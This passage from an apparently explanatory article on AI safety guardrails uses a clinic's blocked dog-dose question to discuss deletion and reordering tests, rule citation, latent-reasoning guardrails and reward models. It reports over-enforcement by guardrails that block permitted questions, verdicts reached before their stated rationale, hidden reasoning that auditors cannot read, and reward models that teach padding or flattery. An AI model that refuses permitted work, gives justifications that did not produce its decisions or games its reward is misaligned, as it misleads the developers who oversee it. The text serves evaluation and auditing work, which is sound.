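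The other possibility is that almost any change to the text would have tipped a borderline verdict. The developer can test for this with an edit that should make no difference, such as a sentence about opening hours added to the same rule. She also needs a message that should remain blocked, for example the owner's question with "a 12 kg child" in place of the dog. If the guardrail applies M2 as she wrote it, she should get these results:

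| Version of M2 | Question about a dog | Question about a child |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Blocked | Blocked |
| With the sentence on animals | Allowed | Blocked |
| With a sentence on opening hours | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deleted | Allowed | Allowed |

She should run each combination several times. Suppose the guardrail blocks the dog question in 19 of 20 runs with the original rule, 18 with the irrelevant sentence added, and one with the sentence on animals added. She can then be fairly confident that the meaning of her edit made the difference. If the question about the child also starts to pass, the new sentence has probably made the guardrail more lenient in general.

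The model's reasoning might mention the new sentence, but that would be weaker evidence than the table, because the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. The test in the bottom row is the most revealing and takes almost no effort to run. If a guardrail still blocks the dog question after M2 is removed, it was not relying on M2, even if it cited M2 in its output.

### Guardrails that accept a policy without relying on it

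Li, Zhao and Xiao ran the deletion test on a large scale. They used DynaBench, a set of conversations that each come with a list of rules (about 14 on average and up to 91). When a conversation broke any rules, they deleted only those rules from its list. The conversation then complied with all the remaining rules, so a guardrail that had flagged it should have changed its verdict to safe.

The three models tested were Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model; its "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before answering; and DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail introduced in *DynaGuard* (2025) to apply rules that developers supply. The prompts reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026) show that DynaGuard receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript, then returns "PASS" or "FAIL", with an explanation if the developer asks for one.

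In another test, on the GuardSet-X dataset, Li, Zhao and Xiao changed only the order of the rules. The order carried no meaning, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

| Model | Verdicts that changed to safe when the broken rule went | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% |
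| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% |

DynaGuard-8B was the most accurate model with the rules in their original order, but it did worst on the deletion test and lost the most accuracy when the rules were reordered. In nearly two-thirds of the deletion cases, it still flagged the conversation after the rule it broke had been removed. Some of those verdicts may have been right, if the people who built the dataset missed a second rule that the conversation broke. But such oversights would have affected the other two models as well, so they can't easily explain why the thinking version of Qwen3-4B scored 82% on the deletion test and DynaGuard-8B only 36%.

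The 64% for plain Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret because it is probably based on few cases. The model's accuracy and F1 on this dataset, compared with those of the other models, imply that it caught fewer than a third of the violations even with the full list of rules, so it had few correct verdicts to change.

When the researchers deleted DynaGuard's whole list of rules, all three models labelled nearly everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%. A developer who only compared a guardrail's results with and without a policy would see a large difference and might conclude that it followed her rules. The more specific test suggests that DynaGuard often needed some list of rules to flag a conversation, but not the particular rule that the conversation broke.

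If most of the training conversations labelled as violations also look harmful by ordinary standards, a model could learn this behaviour from them, much as a classifier can learn to detect drug names instead of the intended rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao go further and argue that DynaGuard's specialised training eroded an ability that general-purpose models keep. This is plausible, but they did not compare the model before and after that training, and they were proposing a rival guardrail.

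A tool like this could mislead the clinic's developer because it looks transparent. She can read the policy, edit it and get a verdict with an explanation, but she can't predict what an edit will do, which is half of what makes a tool transparent. She might add the sentence on animals and find that the guardrail still blocks the dog question. Or the verdict might change because the edit moved M2 down the list, and she might wrongly conclude that the content of the new sentence changed it.

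None of the tests in OpenAI's technical report changes the policy while keeping the content fixed, so the report can't show how gpt-oss-safeguard would do on the deletion test. The 82% for Qwen3-4B's thinking version is mildly encouraging because gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before it answers, but gpt-oss-safeguard would still need to be tested directly.

Other researchers have since built such changes into training and testing. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will adapt to it. Its training data therefore repeat the same content under edited rules, such as a policy with a broader scope or an added exemption. The clinic's sentence about animals is an exemption of this kind. Each repetition is labeled according to its own version of the rules, so a model that judges the content alone will often be wrong. For guardrails that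 check images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores whether the verdict changes when the image stays the same but a different policy reverses the correct decision. A developer choosing a guardrail could ask its maker for a similar score alongside the usual accuracy figures.

### Whether the guardrail cites the right rule

The rule number is the easiest part of the output for the clinic's developer to act on. She can read all the messages that the guardrail blocked under M2 together, or send M2 cases to a vet and the others to the receptionist. This works only if the number is correct, and guardrails are worse at choosing the rule than at judging whether content is acceptable.

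*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models gave the right verdict on content and how often they chose the right risk category from a supplied list, using eight public datasets. On the four datasets related to the training data of the paper's own model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b gave the right verdict 79.7% of the time but the right category only 63.3% of the time. On the other four, the figures were 89.0% and 71.2%. The gap was widest on HEx-PHI, at 97% for the verdict and 51% for the category.

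Newer and larger models do not necessarily score higher. GPT-5.6-terra, a much more recent OpenAI model, scored 83% for verdicts and 54% for categories on the first four datasets. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no special safety training, scored 84% and 72%, beating gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on both. Part of the gap may come from overlapping categories, where a model can make a defensible choice and still be marked wrong.

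Li, Zeng and colleagues trained their own model with separate rewards for the verdict and the category. For an answer in the correct format, the reward was

reward = *a* × (1 if the verdict is right) + *b* × (1 if the category is right), with *a* + *b* = 1

The model received half the reward if it kept writing after its reasoning. After a short round of practice on worked examples, followed by training with this reward, the model chose the right category 78% of the time on the four familiar datasets and 80% on the others. Training the model to get the rule right as well as the verdict seems to help, although it still named the wrong category in about one answer in five.

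Content can also break several rules at once. *AdaGuard* (2026) aims to identify every rule that an agent's behaviour violates. If a message broke both M1 and M2 but the guardrail cited only M2, the clinic's developer could exempt the message from M2 and then see it blocked again under M1.

### Faster guardrails with hidden reasoning

Written reasoning seems to make a guardrail rely more on the rules, but it is slow. In tests by Li, Zhao and Xiao, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B averaged over eight seconds per message, compared with about a quarter of a second for the plain version. To reduce this delay, their Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) moves the reasoning into a form that nobody can read.

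LPG is built on Qwen3-4B and makes each judgement in three stages. It identifies what the user intends, then determines which rules are relevant and whether the content breaks them, and then gives a verdict. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the reasoning for the first two stages in about 40,000 training examples. It was given the correct verdict for each example, so its reasoning always led to that verdict.

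A language model normally reasons by choosing a word, adding it to the text and reading the text again. LPG skips the word. It takes the activations from the model's last layer, passes them through a small network, and feeds the result back in as if it were the next word:

next input = *P*(last-layer activations)

*P* stands for the small network. LPG repeats this step ten times, four for the user's intent and six for the rules. Each step produces a list of numbers instead of a word. The model then prints a result such as "safe" or "unsafe, policy 2".

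The difficult part is getting useful information into those ten lists of numbers. During training, the researchers minimised a weighted sum of four errors:

total error = 2 × verdict + 10 × matching + 1 × written reasoning + 0.5 × summary

The verdict error is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct final words. The matching error compares the model's activations at the end of the hidden steps with its activations at the same point after reading the full reasoning. The written-reasoning error preserves the model's ability to reason in words. For the summary error, extra networks reconstruct a short account of the user's intent and the relevant rules from the hidden steps, which is possible only if the steps hold that information. Matching the activations just before the verdict mattered most, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points.

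The researchers gave each training example a newly drawn list of four to ten rules in random order, to stop the model from learning the order of the rules. They also made a harder version of DynaBench for the final tests. They shuffled the rules in half of its lists and, in 30% of the examples with a violation, deleted the rules that had been broken.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, GuardSet-X | Accuracy, altered DynaBench | Average time per message |
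|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 63.05% | 0.24 s |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 77.25% | 65.01% | 8.38 s |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.00% | 59.48% | 0.23 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 71.82% | 1.30 s |
| LPG-4B | 96.85% | 72.19% | 0.75 s |

Averaged over the two datasets, LPG scored 84.5% accuracy and 77.9% F1, and it ran about 11 times as fast as the thinking version of Qwen3-4B. Most of its lead comes from GuardSet-X, which also supplied over 7,000 of LPG's training examples. On the altered DynaBench, it beat DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 percentage points, and the smaller DynaGuard-4B was three times as fast.

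A better argument for the method is that the alterations lowered LPG's accuracy on DynaBench by only 1.7 points, from 73.9% to 72.2%, while DynaGuard-4B's fell by more than 12. But the altered set mixes shuffled lists, deleted rules and unchanged examples. The researchers don't separately report how often LPG changed its verdict when they deleted only the violated rule, so there is no figure to compare with DynaGuard-8B's 36%.

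Hiding the reasoning lowered accuracy only slightly. A version that wrote it out in full was 0.9 points more accurate on the altered DynaBench but took nearly five times as long. A version that went straight to the verdict, with no hidden steps, was four points less accurate than LPG, so the hidden steps do improve accuracy.

The engineer loses the chance to see where a judgement went wrong. For the dog owner's question, LPG might print "unsafe, policy 2". The clinic's developer would know to look at M2, but not whether the model had missed the dog or treated it as probably invented. Those two errors call for different edits. Written reasoning, even if not always faithful, would give her a guess to test. The networks that turned the hidden steps into summaries might have helped, but LPG drops them after training.

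She still has the rule number, and can delete or edit M2 and see whether the verdict changes. However, Li, Zhao and Xiao report how often LPG's verdicts were right, but not how often it cited the right rule. The results in *GSPR* give reason to doubt that the two figures are close.

### Drafting and revising a policy

If a guardrail does follow its policy, how well the policy is written matters a great deal. OpenAI advises developers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", to say which rule takes priority when two conflict, and to provide a route to human review for unclear cases. The examples should be close to the boundary between what is allowed and what is forbidden. One of OpenAI's ready-written policies for teenagers covers an online dare to take too much Benadryl, an allergy medicine. It allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but forbids the same question with "to try the challenge"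 at the end. Such a pair shows the model which detail changes the answer. The clinic's developer could do the same with her questions about the dog and the child.

A model can also help find weak points in a draft policy. In 2023, OpenAI described a method in which GPT-4 labels content under a draft policy and its labels are compared with those of human experts. Where they differ, the model explains its choice and suggests clearer wording. If the clinic's vet allowed the dog question and the model blocked it under M2, the disagreement would reveal the ambiguity before any owner complained. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this method as its starting point.

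Wu and colleagues tried to have a model write the whole policy. Their system starts from a one-sentence definition of a subject such as harassment. It searches the web for definitions and difficult cases, turns what it finds into short rules, removes duplicates and contradictions, and sorts the rules under headings. It then looks for gaps and searches again. The researchers judged the policy by giving it to a small language model and measuring how well that model moderated content with it.

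Replacing the one-sentence definitions with the drafted policies raised average F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set from 0.752 to 0.792 for one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. Six labelled examples chosen at random did worse than the definitions, which suggests that examples help only if somebody picks them carefully.

To compare machine-drafted rules with experts' rules, Wu and colleagues took the detailed advertisement policy of Taboola, an advertising company where several of them work, and replaced one section at a time with a machine-drafted version. Across four subjects, average F1 was 0.68 with the section missing, 0.75 with the drafted version and about 0.85 with the experts' own. For exploitative advertisements, the draft was almost as good as the original (0.908 against 0.920). It was far worse for financial claims (0.597 against 0.833) because the experts' rules depended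 on the company's own standards and on the exact wording of disclaimers, which the system could not find on the web.

The clinic's developer could expect a similar pattern. A model could probably draft sensible rules about dangerous medicines and suggest cases she hadn't thought of, such as an owner asking about a drug their dog has already swallowed. It could not learn from the web whether her clinic wants to give a figure in milligrams or tell every owner to phone. She would have to settle that with the vets, write the decision into M2, and run the dog and child questions again.

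## Whether a stated reason explains the verdict

Suppose the developer has added the sentence exempting animals from M2, the rule on harmful doses, but the clinic's guardrail still blocks the dog owner's question. Its rationale is "Asks what amount of a common human medicine is dangerous." Before she acts on the rationale, she needs to know whether it explains the verdict. It could fail to do so in three ways.

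The rationale may misapply the policy. This rationale doesn't mention the dog, although M2 now exempts doses for animals. Someone who knows the rule can test for this by reading the policy, the message and the rationale together, and judging whether the rationale describes the message correctly and applies the rule as written.

The verdict may not follow from the rationale. For example, the guardrail might write that the question is about a dog and that M2 exempts animals, then block the question anyway. To check for this, the developer can hide the verdict, ask a colleague which verdict the rationale supports, and compare the colleague's answer with the actual verdict.

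The guardrail may also have reached its verdict before it wrote the rationale. The rationale could then be accurate and lead logically to the verdict without having helped produce it. Reading the rationale can't reveal this, so the developer has to change the reasoning, keep the message the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

A rationale that misapplies the policy may still be faithful. If the guardrail ignored the dog, a rationale that leaves it out is an accurate account of a bad decision, and the developer can use it to find the fault. A rationale that cites the exemption correctly but had no influence on the verdict would be less useful to her.

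### Scoring the path from policy to verdict

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe a guardrail's work as a chain from policy to rationale to decision. They score each link from 1 to 10 and combine the two scores:

*S* = *λ* × (policy grounding) + (1 − *λ*) × (decision entailment)

Policy grounding measures how well the rationale applies the policy to the message, and decision entailment measures how well the verdict follows from the rationale. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts toward the total score. With *λ* at 0.5, a guardrail that scores 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment gets a total of 6, the same as one that scores 6 for both. The first guardrail applies the policy well but gives a verdict that doesn't follow from its rationale. That needs a different fix from the second guardrail's weaknesses, so a developer should keep the two scores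 separate.

A guardrail's verdict can contradict its rationale in two ways. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a violation but the guardrail allows the message. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports allowing the message but the guardrail blocks it. If the clinic's guardrail wrote "the owner wants to harm a person" and returned 0, the result could be dangerous, whereas blocking a message it had just described as harmless would only be a nuisance.

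To reduce both errors, Wang, Chu and colleagues had a larger "teacher" model write rationales, discarded those with a low *S*, and trained smaller guardrails on the rest. They then identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that most affected the rationale and those that most affected the verdict. During further training, they penalised the model when these heads' activations moved away from the pattern found in high-scoring examples. The table gives results for detecting harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model.

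| Version | Average F1 | Average *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.9% | 8.02 |
| Without the teacher's rationales | 75.9% | 9.13 |
| Without the activation step | 81.1% | 9.11 |
| Full method | 81.6% | 9.39 |

The two middle versions have almost the same *S*, but their F1 scores differ by more than five percentage points. A guardrail can therefore be consistent and still wrong fairly often. In the same paper's comparison of training methods, a model trained on pairs of better and worse outputs had a higher *S* than the full method (9.65 against 9.36) but a slightly lower F1.

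Language models produce these scores, and Wang, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they may carry the judge's biases. The untrained model's *S* is 8.02 in one of their comparisons and 8.39 in another, although its F1 is identical in both, so a difference of a few tenths may mean little. The entailment judge is also instructed to deduct points if a rationale overlooks context, which affects whether the rationale is right but not whether the verdict follows from it. A rationale that omitted the dog could lose entailment points even if the verdict to block the message followed from it.

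A fluent defence of a verdict already chosen could get 10 on both scores, so neither can show whether a reason was written after the fact. The training data might even make such reasons more likely, since the teacher was given the correct verdict before it wrote each rationale. The activation step is meant to tie the verdict more closely to the reasoning, but a closer match between activations is only indirect evidence that the verdict depends on the rationale's content.

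### The same guardrail with and without reasoning

If guardrails reach their verdicts by reasoning, removing the reasoning should make them less accurate. Na (2026) tested this in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* with 127,465 conversations used to train an earlier reasoning guardrail, GuardReasoner. Each conversation has labels for whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the model refused, along with a written chain of reasoning that supports those labels.

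Na trained one copy of a small Llama model to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both copies had the same data, training length and other settings. He repeated the comparison with T5, an older type of language model, and also trained LeanGuard, a conventional classifier that reads up to a fixed length of text in one pass and generates no text. The scores below are averages over the three labelling tasks, from three training runs each.

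| Model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| LeanGuard | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90% |

The two Llama scores differ by less than repeated training runs do, so the reasoning made no measurable difference. Na gives the T5 result less weight because T5 may have had trouble recovering from mistakes in its own generated text. GuardReasoner, which went through a further stage of training, scored 82.05% at the same size as the Llama model and 82.50% at 3 billion parameters. LeanGuard did slightly better than both with about a hundredth of the computation. Its score shows that a small classifier is good enough for these tests, but doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because LeanGuard starts from a newer base model.

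LeanGuard had a larger advantage when Na set each tool's threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of acceptable messages. It then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guardrail. The reasoning guardrail's scores were nearly all close to one extreme or the other, so they were poor at ranking messages from most to least suspicious. This weakness could matter more than the F1 scores suggest where violations are rare.

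LeanGuard could also be trained on less data, reaching 81.43% with a quarter of the full set. It reached 82.16% when Na deliberately made 10% of the training labels wrong. Na argues from this second result that heavier guardrails are not more robust, but the only other model in that test was a T5 trained on labels alone, so the test can't show how bad labels would affect a reasoning guardrail.

### What a stable verdict shows

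Na then tested whether the reasoning guardrail reached its verdict before writing its reasoning. He had it write its reasoning several times for each message and took the majority verdict, which changed the verdict on 5.08% of messages. He also trained a linear probe on the guardrail's activations at the point where it gives its verdict, then applied the probe to activations from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning is written, and that the reasoning only justifies it.

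The resampling result fits that conclusion, but it also fits a guardrail that reasons well. A vet who works out a safe dose for a 12 kg dog on two different days may set out the calculation differently, but she should get the same answer. This wouldn't suggest that she had ignored the calculation. Many test messages are also plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so almost any sensible reasoning about them leads to the same verdict. The 5% of verdicts that changed may include a large share of those on borderline messages, which are the most likely to cause complaints.

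The probe adds some evidence of an early decision, but other explanations are possible. It may have merely detected a harmful-sounding subject, which stays the same throughout the reasoning. An average can also stay flat while individual cases rise and fall. Later reasoning might still overturn even a strong early leaning.

The equal F1 scores are even weaker evidence. They show that a model trained without reasoning can do the task equally well, but a model trained to reason might still depend on its reasoning, just as someone who learned to add on paper may need paper even though other people can add in their heads. Testing this would require putting a false step into the guardrail's reasoning, or replacing the reasoning with text supporting the opposite verdict. If the verdict rarely changed to match the altered text, the case that the stated reason is an after-the-fact justification would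 be much stronger.

Na's study has a single author and tests reasoning only in small models. The tasks use fixed categories, so the guardrails never have to apply a rule not seen in training. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that combine several rules or need several steps, and *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers, at the chip company Nvidia, trained a larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised average F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard safety tests, and from 0.845 to 0.878 on tests with custom policies.

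Nearly all the gain on custom policies came from one collection, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. Its policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for instance on slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. An exemption for animal doses also contradicts those rules, though more mildly, so the clinic's guardrail may benefit from reasoning even if Na's did not.

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model to work with or without written reasoning, by having it write its reasoning for half the training examples and go straight to the verdict for the rest. On the standard tests it scored 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without, and on custom policies 0.868 with and 0.855 without. The same trained model produced both sets of scores, so writing out the reasoning probably improved some verdicts. But the effect was small, and the clinic's developer can't tell from an average whether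 the reasoning affected the verdict on the dog.

Their teacher model, like ConsisGuard's, was given the correct labels when it wrote the reasoning used for training. They read 100 of its explanations and found that it often mentioned the label it had been given. They filtered these out, which removes the obvious sign of reasoning backwards from the answer, but the remaining explanations were still written by a model that had been given the answer.

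### Right verdicts with wrong facts

A rationale can also describe the content wrongly, which is easiest to see when the content is an image. Suppose the clinic lets owners send photographs, and a guardrail correctly blocks a picture of a medicine packet, but its rationale gives the figure on the label as 600 mg instead of 200 mg. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the verdicts would not notice the mistake.

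Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, measured such mistakes in guardrails that judge memes. A language model broke each rationale into small factual claims about the image, such as "a man is holding a sign", and a verifier checked each claim against the image. The visual score is the share of claims that the image supports.

They also checked whether rationales with no visual mistakes gave the right reason for the verdict. The attribution score starts at 100% and falls as the average rate of three errors rises: inventing a harm in a harmless meme, missing the harm in a harmful one, and correctly flagging a meme for the wrong reason, such as naming the wrong group as its target.

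The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that reads images and text, on a set of memes called Harm-C. In the basic method, the model writes a rationale and then a verdict. MIND and ALARM add stages of analysis, and DeepEyes lets the model zoom in on parts of the image.

| Method | Accuracy | Visual score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60.5% | 69.1% | 87.5% |
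| MIND | 68.6% | 55.6% | 82.9% |
| ALARM | 66.4% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| DeepEyes | 75.4% | 66.0% | 80.3% |

MIND made the verdicts more accurate, but the share of visual claims in its rationales that the image supported fell from 69.1% to 55.6%. ALARM improved both accuracy and the share of supported claims, but its attribution score fell by more than 13 points, which means its rationales explained the verdicts less well.

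These results show that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a rationale, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the verdicts. A guardrail might add a false detail to its rationale without relying on it, or rely on the detail and be right by luck. MIND's rationales might also make more detailed claims, which are harder to get right. Across the tests, mistakes were more common in claims about objects' properties and relations than in claims about which objects were present. The attribution score also partly measures accuracy, because two of its three errors can occur only when the verdict is wrong. Only the third, flagging a meme for the wrong reason, specifically captures a right verdict with a bad explanation.

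Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the visual mistakes through training. Their model can crop or rotate a picture before it answers. It is rewarded if its claims are better supported than those in a reference rationale written without these tools, and penalized if they are worse supported. With a smaller Qwen model, this raised the visual score on Harm-C from 73.3% to 94.5% and accuracy from 66.4% to 78.0%, but the attribution score rose only from 80.7% to 82.7%. The model described memes much more reliably but was only slightly better at saying what made them harmful. Some of the visual gain may come from learning to satisfy the scoring method, since the training reward and the final score check claims in the same way.

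### Reasoning reconstructed on request

Na suggests using a fast classifier for every message and generating a rationale only when somebody asks for one. This would take little compute, but a rationale written later by another model would be a guess at why the classifier made its decision. More ambitiously, the guardrail could keep a compressed record of its own reasoning, which a second component can turn into text.

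Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, first built ARBITER, a guardrail that reasons in words. It writes the best case that a message is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then a short deliberation that chooses between them. For the dog owner's question, it might argue that he is worried about his pet, then that he wants to poison somebody, and then decide which is more likely. It then gives a verdict and, if it considers the message unsafe, copies out the words that made it unsafe.

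*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes the same team's LR-Guard, which replaces the written arguments with 32 special tokens, eight for each case and sixteen for the deliberation. The team trained the activations at these tokens to resemble ARBITER's activations while it was writing the corresponding text. LR-Guard processes all 32 tokens at once and gives its verdict. If an auditor wants an explanation, a separate set of trained parameters uses the stored activations to write out the two cases and the deliberation, but this text never affects the verdict.

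In tests on single messages, ARBITER took about 9.8 seconds per message. LR-Guard took half a second, or 2.8 seconds when it also produced the reconstruction. LR-Guard's verdicts were about as accurate as ARBITER's, and more accurate in six of nine comparisons.

One person then compared LR-Guard's reconstructions with ARBITER's original text for 100 messages. The reconstruction preserved the meaning of the safe case for 89 messages, the unsafe case for 95 and the deliberation for 84, but all three for only 72. The deliberation's conclusion agreed with LR-Guard's verdict for 85 messages. For the other 15, an auditor would have read a deliberation that did not support the verdict.

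ARBITER had much the same problem, even though it wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Two people read its output for 200 messages and found that the deliberation agreed with the verdict about 85% of the time. Some deliberations may have been cut short by the limit of about 40 tokens. But the deliberations reached the correct conclusion for about 80% of the 200 messages, while the error rates for the full test set imply that the verdicts were right about 86% of the time. If the sample was typical, the verdicts must have drawn on something besides the written deliberation.

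The reconstructions are also trained on the wrong target for an audit, because LR-Guard learns to reproduce what ARBITER wrote. A close match shows that LR-Guard has learned to imitate ARBITER. When the two models disagree about a message, a perfect reconstruction of ARBITER's text would explain a verdict LR-Guard didn't give. The component that writes the text can also read the stored activations for the message, so it might compose a plausible argument from the message and make little use of the 32 tokens.

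Islam and colleagues tested whether those tokens affect the verdict by replacing the activations at the tokens with activations from another message. When the other message had the same correct label, the model became more confident in that label on average. When it had the opposite label, the model's confidence in the right answer generally fell. This is good evidence that the hidden reasoning influences the verdict, and resampling can't replace this sort of experiment. However, the experiment doesn't show that the reconstruction describes that influence correctly.

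Researchers could make the same replacement and read the reconstruction as well. Suppose an engineer took the hidden tokens from "How much ibuprofen is dangerous for a 12 kg child?" and put them into LR-Guard while it was processing the question about the dog. If the verdict changed from safe to unsafe, a faithful reconstruction should also change and give a reason that came from the question about the child. If it still described a worried dog owner, it would be describing the message rather than the decision. It would also help to check whether the reconstruction matches LR-Guard's verdict when LR-Guard and ARBITER disagree, and whether reading it helps people predict LR-Guard's verdicts on similar messages.

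The words that both models copy from a message are easier to check. Islam and colleagues test ARBITER by deleting the copied words, running the message again and seeing whether the model becomes less confident that the message is unsafe. They conclude that ARBITER relies on the words it cites. But they test only messages that ARBITER was right to flag, and the clinic's developer wants to understand one that her guardrail was probably wrong to flag. Deletion also has the same drawbacks here as in word highlighting, so she should compare the result with the effect of deleting an equal number of words that the model did not cite.

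### Checks on the clinic's guardrail

The developer can start by taking 100 recent rationales from her records, hiding the verdicts, and asking two colleagues to mark each one "block", "allow" or "unclear". If both colleagues mark 12 rationales "allow" where the guardrail blocked the message, she has found over-enforcement, and rewriting M2 may not help. For the remaining cases, her colleagues can check each rationale against the message and the policy, and note any that gets a fact wrong or leaves out an exemption.

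She then runs the dog owner's question 20 times and compares the reasons as well as the verdicts. Suppose the guardrail blocks the question every time, but the stated reason is a human medicine in nine runs, possible self-harm in six and a request for a dose in five. The verdict is more stable than any of the reasons, so she shouldn't rely on the single reason in her log. If all 20 runs give the same reason, it may be the real one, or the guardrail may use a stock phrase for questions about medicines.

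The next step is to change the facts that the rationale mentions. It says that the owner asked what amount of a common human medicine is dangerous. The developer suspects that the guardrail is really reacting to a drug's name appearing near the word "dangerous". She writes messages for which the two explanations predict different verdicts:

| Message | If the stated reason is right | If her suspicion is right |
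|---|---|---|
| How much carprofen (a painkiller for dogs) is dangerous for a 12 kg dog? | Allowed | Blocked |
| How much ibuprofen is too much for a 12 kg dog? | Blocked | Allowed |
| Is it dangerous that my dog licked an empty ibuprofen packet? | Allowed | Blocked |

A mixed set of results would suggest that both explanations are incomplete. She should also repeat the earlier test of deleting M2.

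These tests compare the rationale with the guardrail's behaviour, but they don't show whether the reasoning produced the verdict. To test that, she needs a model she can run herself, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. She can write the model's reasoning herself, such as "The question is about a dog, and M2 exempts doses for animals", and let the model add only the verdict. She can do the reverse with a message it normally allows, by supplying reasoning that says the owner wants to harm a person. If she tries each version 20 times and the verdicts rarely change, the written reasoning has little effect on them. If the verdicts usually follow her reasoning, then reasoning can change the verdict, although the model's own reasoning may have had less effect on the original decision.

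If the verdict on the dog stays the same whatever reasoning she supplies, she should base her repair on the messages in the table. She should not tell the owner that the guardrail blocked him because of the printed rationale.

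## Reward models and written rules in training

The main model, rather than the guardrail, may have refused the dog owner's question. If the clinic's developer switches the guardrail off and the assistant still declines to answer, the refusal comes from the main model's training, and she can only report it to the company that made the model. The company's engineers then have to find what in the training caused it, and the reward model is one of the first places to look.

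### From comparisons to a reward

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers. Suppose annotators see two answers to the question about ibuprofen. Answer A is short and accurate. It lists the signs of poisoning and tells the owner to phone now. Answer B is longer and friendlier but gets one of the signs wrong. Each annotator chooses which answer is better, and that choice goes into the dataset.

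The reward model is usually a language model whose last stage outputs a single number, the reward *r*, instead of text. Engineers link the reward to the annotators' choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If *r*(A) is 1.5 and *r*(B) is 0.5, the difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. The training program then calculates an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. The error is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training reduces the total error over many thousands of pairs. Only differences between rewards affect the error, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it, and a reward of 2.45 has no meaning on its own.

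The dataset doesn't record why annotators chose an answer. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that the options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference people responded to. If annotators often chose longer answers because those contained more information, a reward model could reduce its error by rewarding length. The main model, trained to score highly, would then pad its answers. If annotators liked answers that agreed with them, the main model could learn to flatter users in the same way. An engineer who sees only the reward can't tell whether it rose because of accuracy, length or flattery.

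### Rewards built from readable parts

One remedy is to calculate the reward from parts that have names:

*r* = Σ *wₖ* · *cₖ*

Each *cₖ* is a score for one quality of the answer, and *wₖ* is that quality's weight. With three invented qualities, the two answers about ibuprofen might score as follows.

| Part | Weight | Score of A | Adds to A | Score of B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
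| Politeness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Length | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Reward | | | 2.21 | | 2.45 |

B wins even though A is more accurate. As the table shows, B leads by 0.64 on length, which outweighs A's lead of 0.60 on accuracy, and B gains a little more from politeness. If the engineer sets the length weight to zero, A wins by 2.05 to 1.65. She can also calculate in advance that A wins at any length weight below 0.5, so cutting the weight from 0.8 to 0.6 would not change the winner.

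All this depends on each score measuring what its name suggests. A neural network produces the 0.9 for accuracy, and nobody can read how it did so. If that score tends to rise whenever an answer states figures confidently, the engineer can remove length from the sum and still end up with a model that confidently states wrong doses.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues built a model of this kind, described in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025). They fixed ten concepts in advance, including correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety, and the model computes its reward only from its scores on those ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the training labels by judging which of two answers was better on each concept, so the "correctness" score reflects GPT-4o's interpretation of the word. Some of the concepts are also vague. If most of the weight fell on "helpfulness", an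 engineer would learn little more than that the model rewards good answers.

In this model, a second network chooses the weights for each prompt. This is sensible because length matters more in an essay than in an emergency, but it makes the model harder to predict than the invented example. The engineer can read the weights used for the ibuprofen question but doesn't know what they will be for the next one.

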